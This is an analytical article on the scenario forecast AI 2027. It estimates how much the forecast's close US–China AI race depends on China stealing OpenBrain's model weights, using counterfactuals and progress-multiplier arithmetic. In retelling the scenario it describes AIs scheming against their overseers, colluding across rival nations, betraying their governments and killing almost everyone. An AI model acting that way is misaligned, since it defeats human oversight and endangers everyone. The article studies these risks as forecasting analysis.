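# How much the US–China AI race in scenario forecasts depends on a single model theft

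## What does it mean for a forecast race to depend on a theft?

A scenario forecast describes one possible future as a dated chain of events, so that readers can see how the parts fit together and dispute them one at a time. The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, China steals the leading American AI company's trained model, and the two countries then race towards superhuman AI about two months apart. Anyone using the forecast has to ask whether roughly the same race would have followed if the theft had failed.

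Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal a copy of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. By October 2027 OpenBrain is running Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and its safety staff have evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives must choose between carrying on and slowing down. AI 2027 has an ending for each choice. In the race ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the slowdown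 ending humans remain in control.

### What a follower can steal, imitate or lack

An AI model of this kind is a very large neural network, and its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some companies publish their weights; Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) explains "open weights" as AI that people can run themselves if they have the hardware. A thief gets the same ability without the owner's consent. In *AI 2027*, the thieves steal a file of about three terabytes in some 25 pieces. They gain a finished research assistant that they can continue to train, but they do not necessarily learn how to build its successor.

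That knowledge belongs to a different category, algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished findings about how to build and train models. They help a follower get better models out of the chips it already has, and they are much easier to steal than model weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) compares stealing two terabytes of weights a month with stealing one kilobyte of secrets a month. He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give about two billion. He estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, so a rival can get them by hiring or bribing employees.

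Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, requires neither the weights nor the secrets. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses it on its own models. The company lets a model think for longer, or runs many copies of it together, and then trains a new model to reach the same results with less computing. A rival can do something similar with a model it does not own if it can query the model and collect the answers, though the resulting imitation may be partial. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so there are no public answers for a rival to collect.

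Compute is the chips and computing time that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Nobody can copy chips over a network, and weights, secrets and distillation are all worth less without them. Stolen weights need chips to run on, secrets need chips for the experiments that put them to use, and distillation needs them because it is a form of training. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets, but Russia gets little from them because it has no notable AI project of its own. China's position is quite different, but compute limits its companies too. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in 2026, Kyle Chan named access to compute as the constraint on Chinese AI labs, especially start-ups, and attributed it to American export controls and a shortage of capital.

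### Leads in calendar time

Forecasters usually state a lead as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Chan, for example, puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. The length of the lead depends on which models are compared. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 in-house for some time before it released o1. A lead counted between release dates can therefore be shorter than the lead between the companies' in-house models, which is the one that matters in the scenario.

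Calendar time also becomes harder to interpret once AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes the speed-up with a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks researchers would need, without any AI from after 2024, to make as much algorithmic progress as they make in one week with AI help. At a multiplier of 3, one month yields three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so a multiplier of 3 means that results arrive three times as fast, which is a stronger claim than saying that researchers write code three times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the model behind their forecast in December 2025, but the definition doesn't depend on that model.

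The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, and *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growing compute. A multiplier of 3 therefore roughly doubles the overall pace (half of 3 plus half of 1). The multiplier is also relative to the speed of ordinary research. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns after ten years, faster research would hit the same diminishing returns sooner.

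A made-up example shows how the lead and the multiplier interact. Suppose a follower is six months of ordinary algorithmic work behind, and leave compute aside. With no AI help it reaches the leader's present level in six months, so the lead is six months. With a multiplier of 3 it gets there in two. As a formula:

lead in months = ordinary months of work still to do ÷ the follower's multiplier

Stolen weights can change both parts of this fraction. They give the follower a model it had not yet built, which reduces the work it has left, and they may help it do the rest faster. If the leader has a multiplier of 3 and the follower has none, the gap grows by two months of ordinary work each calendar month. The size of the lead therefore depends on both sides' multipliers, and a theft can change the follower's.

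### Three questions that "depends on" runs together

The claim that the race in *AI 2027* depends on the theft is hard to defend if it means that there would otherwise be no race. The scenario has OpenBrain in "twin arms races", against China and its American competitors, in late 2025, more than a year before the theft. By the middle of 2026 the Chinese leadership has begun to pool the country's AI research. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the theft made the arms race stronger than before because it brought China closer, which implies that a race was already under way. Events outside the scenario also suggest that the race does not require the theft. When a Chinese company announced Kimi K3, a powerful model with a promised open release, in July 2026, the news moved stock prices and fed American fears about a shrinking lead, according to Chatham House.

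The claim might instead be that, without the theft, the gap would not be small when the decisive choice comes. Lifland told AXRP that China is still close at the decision point "because of the model weight theft". Dean likewise keeps China about six months behind until the theft narrows the lead. This is evidence of how the authors built the story, but it does not settle whether China would have closed the gap by other means without the theft. That depends on what secrets, distillation and China's own research could have achieved with the chips available.

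The claim could also mean that American leaders would have decided differently without the theft. Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same two-month gap, but the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members changing sides. A gap of that size therefore doesn't determine the decision in the scenario, though it does affect how much a slowdown would put at risk. Those who want to carry on argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead, and this happens in the slowdown ending, with OpenBrain and DeepCent having AIs of similar ability by December 2027. A longer lead would have left more room for the same slowdown, but leaders might still not have taken it. In the race ending, DeepCent slips to three months behind and China offers large concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leadership asks the President why they should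 stop when they are winning.

These questions can have different answers. If, without the theft, DeepCent were eight months behind in October 2027 and the committee still voted 6–4 to carry on, the theft would have mattered a great deal to the gap but not to the existence of the race or to the decision. If instead the thieves succeeded but DeepCent had too few chips to do much with the stolen model, the gap would hardly change. The break-in might still alarm officials enough to swing two votes, in which case the theft would affect the decision and almost nothing else.

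The second case works because the story combines two events, China obtaining the weights and the United States finding out. In the scenario, an AI monitor detects the transfer the same morning, and Dean expects the American government to learn of such a theft within a month. But an undetected theft would help DeepCent without alarming Washington, while a failed attempt that was discovered would alarm Washington without helping DeepCent. "No theft" can therefore mean either that China never tries or that it tries, fails and is discovered.

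A useful counterfactual removes as little as possible. To test how much the size of the gap between the US and China depends on the theft, that means removing only the stolen copy of the model's weights and keeping the chips, the pooling of Chinese research, and the rest of the spying. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence has probably been keeping up with OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years by February 2027, and has stolen code from time to time. A test that removed all espionage would wrongly attribute the effects of these other leaks to the theft of the weights.

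### Premise, sufficient cause or device

An event in a scenario can play one of three roles in an outcome. It is a premise if the outcome would change without it. It is one of several sufficient causes if it would produce the outcome by itself, but something else would produce it if the event were absent. It is a device if it does not contribute to the outcome and only dramatizes what would happen anyway.

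Besides the theft, *AI 2027* has clear examples of each. The race ending rests on the premise that the AIs running the American economy and government do not share human goals. In the slowdown ending, the American AIs do share them, and people survive. The biological weapon that kills almost everyone in the race ending is one of several sufficient causes. Lifland told AXRP that the catastrophe is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, and that the weapon is the mechanism the scenario happens to specify. The researchers who go to bed each night in June 2027 and wake to another week's worth of progress are a device. The image conveys the pace of research at that point in the story, and cutting it would not require any later changes.

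The distinction matters because every detailed scenario contains events that are individually doubtful. Lifland told AXRP that he would give the particular goals the authors assigned to their AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and that they chose something specific anyway because a concrete story is more useful to argue with. How much a doubtful event weakens a forecast depends on its role. Let *p* be the chance that a theft succeeds, *a* the chance of a close race if it does, and *b* the chance of a close race if it does not. Then:

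chance of a close race = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 60% and *a* is 80%. If the theft is close to being a premise, *b* is low, say 10%, and the chance of a close race is 52%. If China has other ways to keep up, *b* might be 70%, and the chance rises to 76%. Better security at American companies would make a close race much less likely in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

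The formula does not distinguish a sufficient cause from a device, because *b* is close to *a* for both. The opposite test, which keeps the event and removes the other causes, can tell them apart because only a sufficient cause still produces the outcome. For the theft, the test is whether the stolen file would keep DeepCent close even if DeepCent had no leaked secrets, no distilled models and only modest research of its own.

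Real cases will often fall between these roles, because a theft might account for only part of a gain, such as one month out of four. The same theft can also have different roles for different claims in a forecast. It could be a premise for the claim that the gap is two months in October 2027, but only a device for the claim that there is a race at all.

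## Which later events in AI 2027 need the theft?

By the time Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, both governments in AI 2027 already treat AI as a contest. Some of what they do afterwards is a reaction to the theft, but much of it continues plans made months earlier. To separate the two, we can go through the events in order and check the cause AI 2027 gives for each.

### What happens before February 2027

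In *AI 2027*, China turns to AI in mid-2026, more than half a year before the theft. The General Secretary had distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he starts to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work among their data centres. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre for DeepCent and secure housing for its researchers, and sends over 80% of the country's new AI chips there. According to a chart in the online edition, the zone holds 40% of China's AI compute in the month of the theft and 70% by the end of 2027. Some party members are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which would deprive the West of its advantage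 in chips.

Chinese companies are falling behind in algorithms because their weaker models help less with research, so the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. The agencies think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders therefore debate whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being too late. They are well informed. Dean estimates that in December 2026, about 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to important secrets are leaking them to China.

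The US government also starts to act before the theft. The Defense Department begins to contract directly with OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the idea of nationalising OpenBrain, but the President decides against major action for now and adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China steals the model before these requirements can help.

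### The reactions in February 2027

After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent further thefts of weights. The theft is the immediate cause, but Dean calls it only part of the government's motive, the other part being the AIs' growing abilities. The President had also just tightened OpenBrain's security terms without any theft to prompt him. The government would therefore probably have taken some further role in the company's security during 2027 even without the theft, although that role might have come later and been milder.

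Even if the government discovers a theft, it may not respond quickly. Dean cites a poll that asked ten participants in an AI security workshop what would happen if the government learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a set of hacking problems. They gave about a 33% chance that it would urgently bring security up to the highest standard within six months. Dean assumes that this upgrade takes about twelve months.

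The American cyberattacks on DeepCent are the event most explicitly linked to the theft, since the President authorises them in retaliation for it. They do no serious immediate damage because China has already cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. There would still be sabotage without the theft. Dean forecasts that both sides will make minor attempts to corrupt each other's training data in 2026, and that the attacks will become more aggressive in 2027, "especially after" the theft.

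Dean's figures suggest that the retaliation itself matters little. He estimates that American sabotage lowers DeepCent's progress multiplier by 2% in December 2026 and by 3% in April 2027, two months after the theft. The reduction rises to 10% in August and 40% in December, and Dean attributes the December figure to OpenBrain's large advantage in AI hacking. If the stolen model helped DeepCent keep up in hacking too, the theft might even have made American sabotage less effective.

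In AI 2027, the theft and the retaliation together raise tensions, and both sides reposition forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. These events explain the timing of the moves, but Taiwan is a likely flashpoint because of its chip factories. In 2026, Chinese hawks suggest invading, and they press for action again in August 2027, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China is preparing to invade by December 2027 "anyway".

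The two countries tighten security for different reasons, and only part of China's tightening follows from the theft. China hardens its data centres from mid-2026 because it fears American cyberattacks. Dean expects it to keep few research ideas secret while it is well behind, since its companies gain more by sharing ideas with one another and have little that would help the Americans. Once the theft narrows the gap, China begins to restrict what its researchers can see and to watch them closely. America's last informant in the Chinese project is gone by May 2027. Without the theft, China would have had less reason for these restrictions, and the United States might have kept its informant for longer.

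OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' high-bandwidth connections, which makes another theft of weights much slower. By May its defence contract also requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Some foreign employees, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their access or their jobs. AI 2027 does not specify whether the clearance rule was among the terms the President added before the theft. Despite these measures, one spy stays and keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

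DeepCent could not do its research with Agent-2 without the stolen weights. The company has several kinds of chips that are hard to use together, and it uses Agent-2 to work on the problem. Within about a month, the chips run almost as efficiently as American ones. By August, DeepCent has also trained the stolen model further. OpenBrain's progress does not depend on the theft, because it builds Agent-3 in March with the help of its own copies of Agent-2.

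If China tried to steal the weights and was caught, the White House would probably still send in security staff and might well retaliate, and forces might still move around Taiwan. If China never tried, there would be no attempt in February to trigger these reactions. But China could then use its one chance to try to steal Agent-3 a few months later, so a fair test has to exclude that attempt too.

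The table below covers the main events up to October 2027. Its last column assumes that China never attempts the theft, and the answers there are inferences from the rest of the story.

| Event | Stated cause | Would it probably happen anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team (February) | The theft; Dean adds growing AI capabilities | Yes, but perhaps later and in a milder form |
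| US cyberattacks on DeepCent (February) | Retaliation for the theft | Not this attack, but other sabotage would continue |
| Military moves around Taiwan (February) | Tension after the theft and the retaliation | Not at that moment; later moves over chips are likely |
| China hardens its data centres (from mid-2026) | Fear of US cyberattacks | Yes, it begins before the theft |
| China restricts and watches its researchers (to mid-2027) | The smaller gap after the theft and fear of sabotage | Later, if China caught up by other means |
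| DeepCent does research with Agent-2 (from February) | The stolen weights | No |
| US tightens export controls and plans for strikes on Chinese data centres (August) | The visible speed of AI progress and fear of losing to China | Yes |
| DeepCent is "just two months behind" (September and October) | No single cause given | Doubtful |
| Government representatives join a committee overseeing OpenBrain (October) | Misalignment, the company's power and concerns such as job losses | Yes |

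### The summer and autumn of 2027

From March onwards, the scenario rarely gives the theft as a reason for what people do. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 after trailing American companies push for regulations to slow it down. The mood in Washington turns grim in August because officials now see that AIs are doing most of the AI research. They worry about nuclear deterrence, and that a six-month lead could be enough to leave an opponent defenceless. The government tightens restrictions on chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also makes plans to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened, and asks the Pentagon to plan an attack on Chinese data centres. Officials would have grounds for all of this even without the theft, if they knew that China had a serious national AI project and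 that AI progress was accelerating.

There would be less cause for alarm if China were far behind. AI 2027's August passage comes closest to explaining why the gap is small. DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2, and China learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before losing its last spy. AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind, but doesn't say how much of its progress comes from the stolen model, the leaked secrets or its own work. It adds that DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on.

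In September, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until it can find out whether the model is working against it. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind", so a pause could give China the lead. Opponents of a pause repeat the point to the oversight committee in October. Neither passage mentions the theft, which matters to the debate mainly through its effect on the size of the gap. The case against a pause would be just as strong if DeepCent had come within two months some other way, but much weaker if the gap were eight months.

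The committee does not need the theft. By October a whistleblower has revealed the evidence against Agent-4, the public is angry, and the White House fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. AI 2027 lists the worries that lead the government to tighten its control, and Chinese espionage is not among them. The October change is therefore quite different from the one in February, although both give the government more power over OpenBrain.

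### The Chinese AI in the race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The oversight committee continues to trust the AIs, partly because China is only a few months behind. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries rapidly build robot factories and new weapons.

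DeepCent's newest AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 the two governments make peace by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor the AIs designed together. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both countries but serves the AIs instead, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

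*AI 2027* never traces DeepCent-2 to the stolen weights. DeepCent's work with Agent-2 presumably contributed to the research behind DeepCent-2, but the scenario doesn't say so. It gives few details about the Chinese AI's goals, explaining in a footnote that these "didn't seem important".

DeepCent-2 is also much weaker than Agent-5, its American counterpart. DeepCent-2 is "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by the middle of that year. Dean estimates progress multipliers of 1,000 for OpenBrain and 200 for DeepCent for December 2027. The false peace needs a Chinese AI strong enough to make a fight unattractive, and DeepCent-2 can be that strong without matching Agent-5.

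The loss of human control depends even less on China. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, and DeepCent-2 appears only after that. By then Agent-5 is advising senior officials and earning their trust. Without a capable Chinese AI, Agent-5 would have needed another argument for its role in the military and might have had no peace deal to exploit, but it could still have taken over. A close rival matters most to this ending earlier, when it gives the committee a reason not to stop Agent-4.

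### The Chinese AI in the slowdown ending

The slowdown ending begins when the committee responds to public pressure and its own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 can speed up research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain rebuilds, so the slowdown directly causes their near-equality in December 2027. The theft contributes only by shortening OpenBrain's lead beforehand.

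A longer lead could have changed much of this ending. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to move other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. He does this to protect a shrinking lead, and with a lead of eight months he would have had less reason to act so soon. OpenBrain might also have had longer to check its later models. In April 2028 some people beg for more time before trusting Safer-4, the first superintelligent model in this ending, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is "hot on their tails". A near-equal Chinese AI therefore affects events more here than in the race ending, where America is pulling ahead.

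The Chinese AI's most important act in this ending is to betray China. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to betray the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The AIs give the two governments a peace treaty to sign, and the same mechanism enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, AI systems sabotage attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

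AI 2027 does not attribute this betrayal to the stolen model either. It calls DeepCent-1 China's "own model" and describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with some tendency to flatter. In January 2028 DeepCent suspects that DeepCent-1 has the same problem as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It has few alignment experts and chooses a quick fix that appears to work. Without Agent-2, DeepCent would have been further behind and under at least as much pressure to hurry.

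The bargain does not require equal partners. Safer-4 and the United States are the stronger side, so they get most of the resources, and a weaker DeepCent-2 would presumably have settled for less. The bargain does require China to have a superhuman AI that its government trusts by the summer of 2028. Without one, Safer-4 would have had no accomplice inside the Chinese state. The American President had already chosen in February to seek outright victory rather than compromise, and a weaker China would have given him less reason to change his mind.

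## How large would the American lead be in AI 2027 without the theft?

In AI 2027, opponents of pausing Agent-4 argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. Without the theft, DeepCent could have been under three months behind or more than eight, according to a rough estimate based on numbers in the scenario and its supplements. The estimate depends mostly on how fast Chinese research would have gone without the stolen model.

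### The forecast's own figures

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and stays there until the theft. By August 2027 it is two months behind and, according to *AI 2027*, working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The table lists these lags with the progress multipliers. The multipliers for December 2026 and April 2027 come from Dean, and the rest come from the scenario.

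| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | – | About six months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | About six months |
| January 2027 | 3 | – | About six months |
| March 2027 | 4 | – | – |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | Two months |
| September 2027 | 50 | – | Two months |

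The two-month lag fits the multipliers well, since DeepCent's AIs speed up research in August as much as OpenBrain's did in June. "Half the pace" is less exact, because DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is 40% of OpenBrain's 25.

One AI 2027 author has elsewhere put China's lag at two to three months through 2027. The AI Futures Project's blog post *Why America Wins* puts China three to six months behind through 2028 and never able to close the gap fully. The longer period may explain some of the difference, because DeepCent falls further behind in the race ending. But that range still excludes the two-month lag that the scenario gives for August to October 2027. The two-month figure is therefore approximate, and any calculated lag between one and three months agrees with it about as well as can be expected.

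### Four versions of the summer of 2027

The calculation below is this reference's own simplified arithmetic, not the authors' model. It runs from 1 March to 31 August 2027 and holds each of OpenBrain's multipliers constant until the scenario gives the next one. The unit is an ordinary month, meaning the algorithmic progress that researchers would make in a month without AI help. OpenBrain's progress after 1 March is then:

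- March to May: 3 months × 4 = 12 ordinary months
- June and July: 2 months × 10 = 20 ordinary months
- August: 1 month × 25 = 25 ordinary months
- Total: 57 ordinary months

A rival six months behind OpenBrain on 1 March 2027 is where OpenBrain was on 1 September 2026. Over those six months, OpenBrain progresses at twice the ordinary rate until the end of December and at three times the ordinary rate in January and February. The rival is therefore (4 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 14 ordinary months of progress behind.

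The lag here is the time since OpenBrain was at DeepCent's present level. When research is accelerating, this can differ from the time DeepCent needs to catch up, but calculating it doesn't require guessing how fast DeepCent will work after August.

Case A includes the theft. It assumes that the stolen model brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain on 1 March, and that DeepCent then progresses at half OpenBrain's pace. By the end of August, DeepCent has made 57 ÷ 2 = 28.5 ordinary months of progress. OpenBrain had made 12 by 1 June and needed another 16.5 ÷ 10 = 1.65 months to reach 28.5, which it did around 20 July. DeepCent's lag is therefore 3 − 1.65 = 1.35 months.

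In case B, without the theft, DeepCent starts 14 ordinary months of progress behind, but leaked research lets it work at half OpenBrain's pace. By the end of August it is 28.5 − 14 = 14.5 ordinary months past OpenBrain's 1 March level. OpenBrain reached that point 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25 calendar months after 1 June, so DeepCent is 2.75 calendar months behind.

Case C also has no theft, and it assumes that DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's path six months later. On 31 August, DeepCent therefore reaches the level OpenBrain had at the end of February.

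Case D is like case C, but DeepCent works at half the speed. From March to June it makes half of OpenBrain's progress from September to December 2026, which is 4 × 1 = 4 ordinary months. In July and August it makes half of OpenBrain's progress from January and February, which is 2 × 1.5 = 3. It started at −14, so it ends August at −7. OpenBrain was at −6 on 1 January and at −7 half a month earlier, in mid-December, so the lag is 8.5 months.

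| Case | DeepCent's level on 31 August, in ordinary months from OpenBrain's level on 1 March | Lag in calendar months | Gap in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: theft, then half OpenBrain's pace | 28.5 | 1.4 | 28.5 |
| B: no theft, but still half OpenBrain's pace | 14.5 | 2.8 | 42.5 |
| C: no theft, OpenBrain's path six months later | 0 | 6 | 57 |
| D: no theft, the same path at half speed | −7 | 8.5 | 64 |

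The theft shortens the lag by about 1.4 months if B is the right alternative, but by about seven months if D is. The estimates differ because B and D rest on different assumptions about DeepCent's research in the six months after the theft, not about what the theft achieves in February.

The cases differ widely in how capable DeepCent's models are when OpenBrain is about to have Agent-4. In case B, DeepCent has roughly what OpenBrain had in early June. In case C, it is only about to get its own version of Agent-3, the first AI to outperform the best human programmers. In case D, it does not yet have a model as good as the January version of Agent-2.

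### Why the lag shrinks while the gap grows

In Case B, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace for six months, yet its lag falls from 6 calendar months to 2.8. The gap in progress still triples, from 14 ordinary months to 42.5. The lag falls because OpenBrain makes far more progress in each calendar month by August 2027. Being one month behind meant missing 2 ordinary months of progress in late 2026 and 25 in August 2027.

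The same thing happens in the other cases. In case A, the gap is 28.5 ordinary months of research at the speed of unaided humans, although OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level only six weeks earlier. In case C, the lag stays at six months while the gap grows from 14 ordinary months to 57.

These results depend on the summer's acceleration. If OpenBrain's multiplier had stayed at 4 from March to August, OpenBrain would have made 24 ordinary months of progress and DeepCent, at half the pace, would have made 12. With the theft, DeepCent would have ended three months behind. Without it, DeepCent would have ended at −2, a level OpenBrain had reached in early February, and so would have been about 6.7 months behind. DeepCent's half pace would then have lengthened the lag slightly instead of cutting it by more than half.

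Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for slower acceleration. Assuming OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, they estimate when it would have an AI that does all the work of the best human researchers, faster and more cheaply. Their median is July 2027, but their 80% range runs to March 2028. Towards the slow end of that range, the lag of a follower at half pace would not shrink by the end of August, and the theft would be worth more calendar time.

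Dean's estimates of hacking ability also show how a short lag can hide a large gap in ability. He estimates the length of hacking task each company's AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a top team of five people. In April 2027, the figure is 24 hours for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent. It rises to 400 and 100 hours in August, and to 200,000 and 4,000 in December. OpenBrain's advantage therefore grows from about 2.4 times to 50 times in eight months, although DeepCent never falls more than a few months behind in the story. The scenario's Chinese leadership similarly concludes in August that small differences in AI ability will soon become critical gaps in military power.

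If OpenBrain stopped work altogether, the useful measure would be how long DeepCent needed to catch up. At its August pace of 12.5 ordinary months per calendar month, DeepCent would need 28.5 ÷ 12.5 = 2.3 months in case A and 3.4 months in case B. A three-month pause would therefore lose the lead in case A and just keep it in case B. The gap in ability, which is large in every case, is more useful for judging whether America could win a cyberwar in August.

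### How much the assumptions matter

Raising the multiplier in steps is a simplification. Kokotajlo and Lifland have it rise exponentially between milestones, and they give 5 for the superhuman coder that arrives in March, where the scenario gives 4. The scenario's 25 for August matches their figure for an AI that can replace the best researchers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), another supplement to the scenario, gives quarterly averages of 4, 10 and 50 for the first three quarters of 2027, which are higher than the steps used above. The next table repeats cases A and B with each of these changes and with two more that concern compute.

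| Change to the calculation | Lag in case A (theft) | Lag in case B (no theft, half pace) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |
| Multiplier of 5 instead of 4 from March to May | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Multiplier rises smoothly, reaching 50 on 1 September | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Quarterly averages from *Compute Forecast* | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's pace instead of 50% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
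| Ordinary growth in compute included | 1.5 | 3.7 |

Case A stays between 1.3 and 1.9 months, although the gap in ordinary months rises from 28.5 to 44 with the smooth curve and to 67 with the quarterly averages. Case B varies more, from 1.7 to 3.8 months, because DeepCent starts behind and the lag depends on how much the summer's acceleration shortens that early deficit. Case C is six months whatever the multipliers are, and the quarterly averages lower case D only from 8.5 months to 8.

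The 40% row needs some explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as the speed-up its AIs would bring to a company with OpenBrain's staff and compute, so DeepCent's multiplier reflects how good its AIs are but not its shortage of chips. *Security Forecast* gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 5 in April and 25 in August, and DeepCent 4 and 10. If both multipliers rise exponentially between those dates, DeepCent makes about 53% as much progress as OpenBrain over the four months, which seems to support the assumption of half the pace but doesn't account for the chip shortage.

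To allow for that shortage, we can use their guess, based on informal surveys, that a research team with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of its usual speed. Extending this rule to a company with half the compute gives about 76%. Multiplying 53% by 76% gives 40%. At that pace the lag in case A is 1.9 months, close to the scenario's two.

The basic calculation also ignores growth in compute, as does *Takeoff Forecast*. Dean expects OpenBrain's average compute to rise from the equivalent of 7 million Nvidia H100 chips in the first quarter of 2027 to 12 million in the third. Since growing compute accounts for about half of normal progress in the scenario, the last row of the table sets OpenBrain's overall pace to the average of the multiplier and 1, and DeepCent's to half of that. OpenBrain then accelerates less, so a follower that starts six months behind ends up 3.7 months behind instead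 of 2.8.

Sabotage would probably make little difference by August. Dean has OpenBrain losing 3% to it that month, compared with DeepCent's 10%. He treats his multipliers as already reduced by sabotage, so subtracting these losses again would count them twice. The calculation leaves out how sabotage might differ without the theft, but a few percentage points more or less would not move DeepCent from one case to another.

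In case A, China also gets the full benefit of the theft at once. In the scenario, DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and the copy is already out of date because OpenBrain updates the model every day. If the copy has OpenBrain's level of 1 February and DeepCent makes no progress in March, DeepCent ends August at −3 + 26.5 = 23.5, and the lag is 1.85 months. These delays, like the lower pace, bring case A closer to the scenario's figure.

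### Could DeepCent keep up half the pace without Agent-2?

Cases A and B both assume that DeepCent speeds up whenever OpenBrain does, which is a strong assumption when DeepCent's models are much weaker. On 1 August in case B, DeepCent is at the level OpenBrain reached in mid-March, when OpenBrain's multiplier was 4. At half speed, models of that quality would give DeepCent about 2 ordinary months of progress per calendar month, but case B has it making 12.5 in August.

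If DeepCent gets half as much from each model as OpenBrain did, its own research supplies only about 9 of the 28.5 ordinary months it gains in case B. Leaks would have to supply the other 20 or so, even after allowing for each leak improving the models DeepCent uses next. In case A, DeepCent would need only about 11 ordinary months of outside help. China's last spy inside OpenBrain could supply some of that help.

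We can also remove the leaks and let DeepCent's pace depend only on the models it has, still at half speed. If it starts level with OpenBrain on 1 March, it makes 2 ordinary months of progress per calendar month and is 12 ordinary months past that starting level by the end of August. OpenBrain reached that point on 1 June, so the lag is three months. If DeepCent starts six months behind, it makes 1 ordinary month of progress per calendar month and ends August 8 ordinary months short of OpenBrain's 1 March level. OpenBrain was at that point on 1 December, so the lag is nine months, slightly more than in case D, where DeepCent's multiplier rose with the calendar.

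| | Leaks sustain half OpenBrain's pace | No leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2 | 1.4 months | 3 months |
| No theft | 2.8 months | 9 months |

On these figures, either the stolen model or a very good supply of leaks would be enough to keep DeepCent within about three months of OpenBrain, so the race could stay close without the theft. If leaks could not supply anywhere near 20 ordinary months of progress in half a year, the close race would depend much more on the theft, because without it DeepCent would be six months or more behind.

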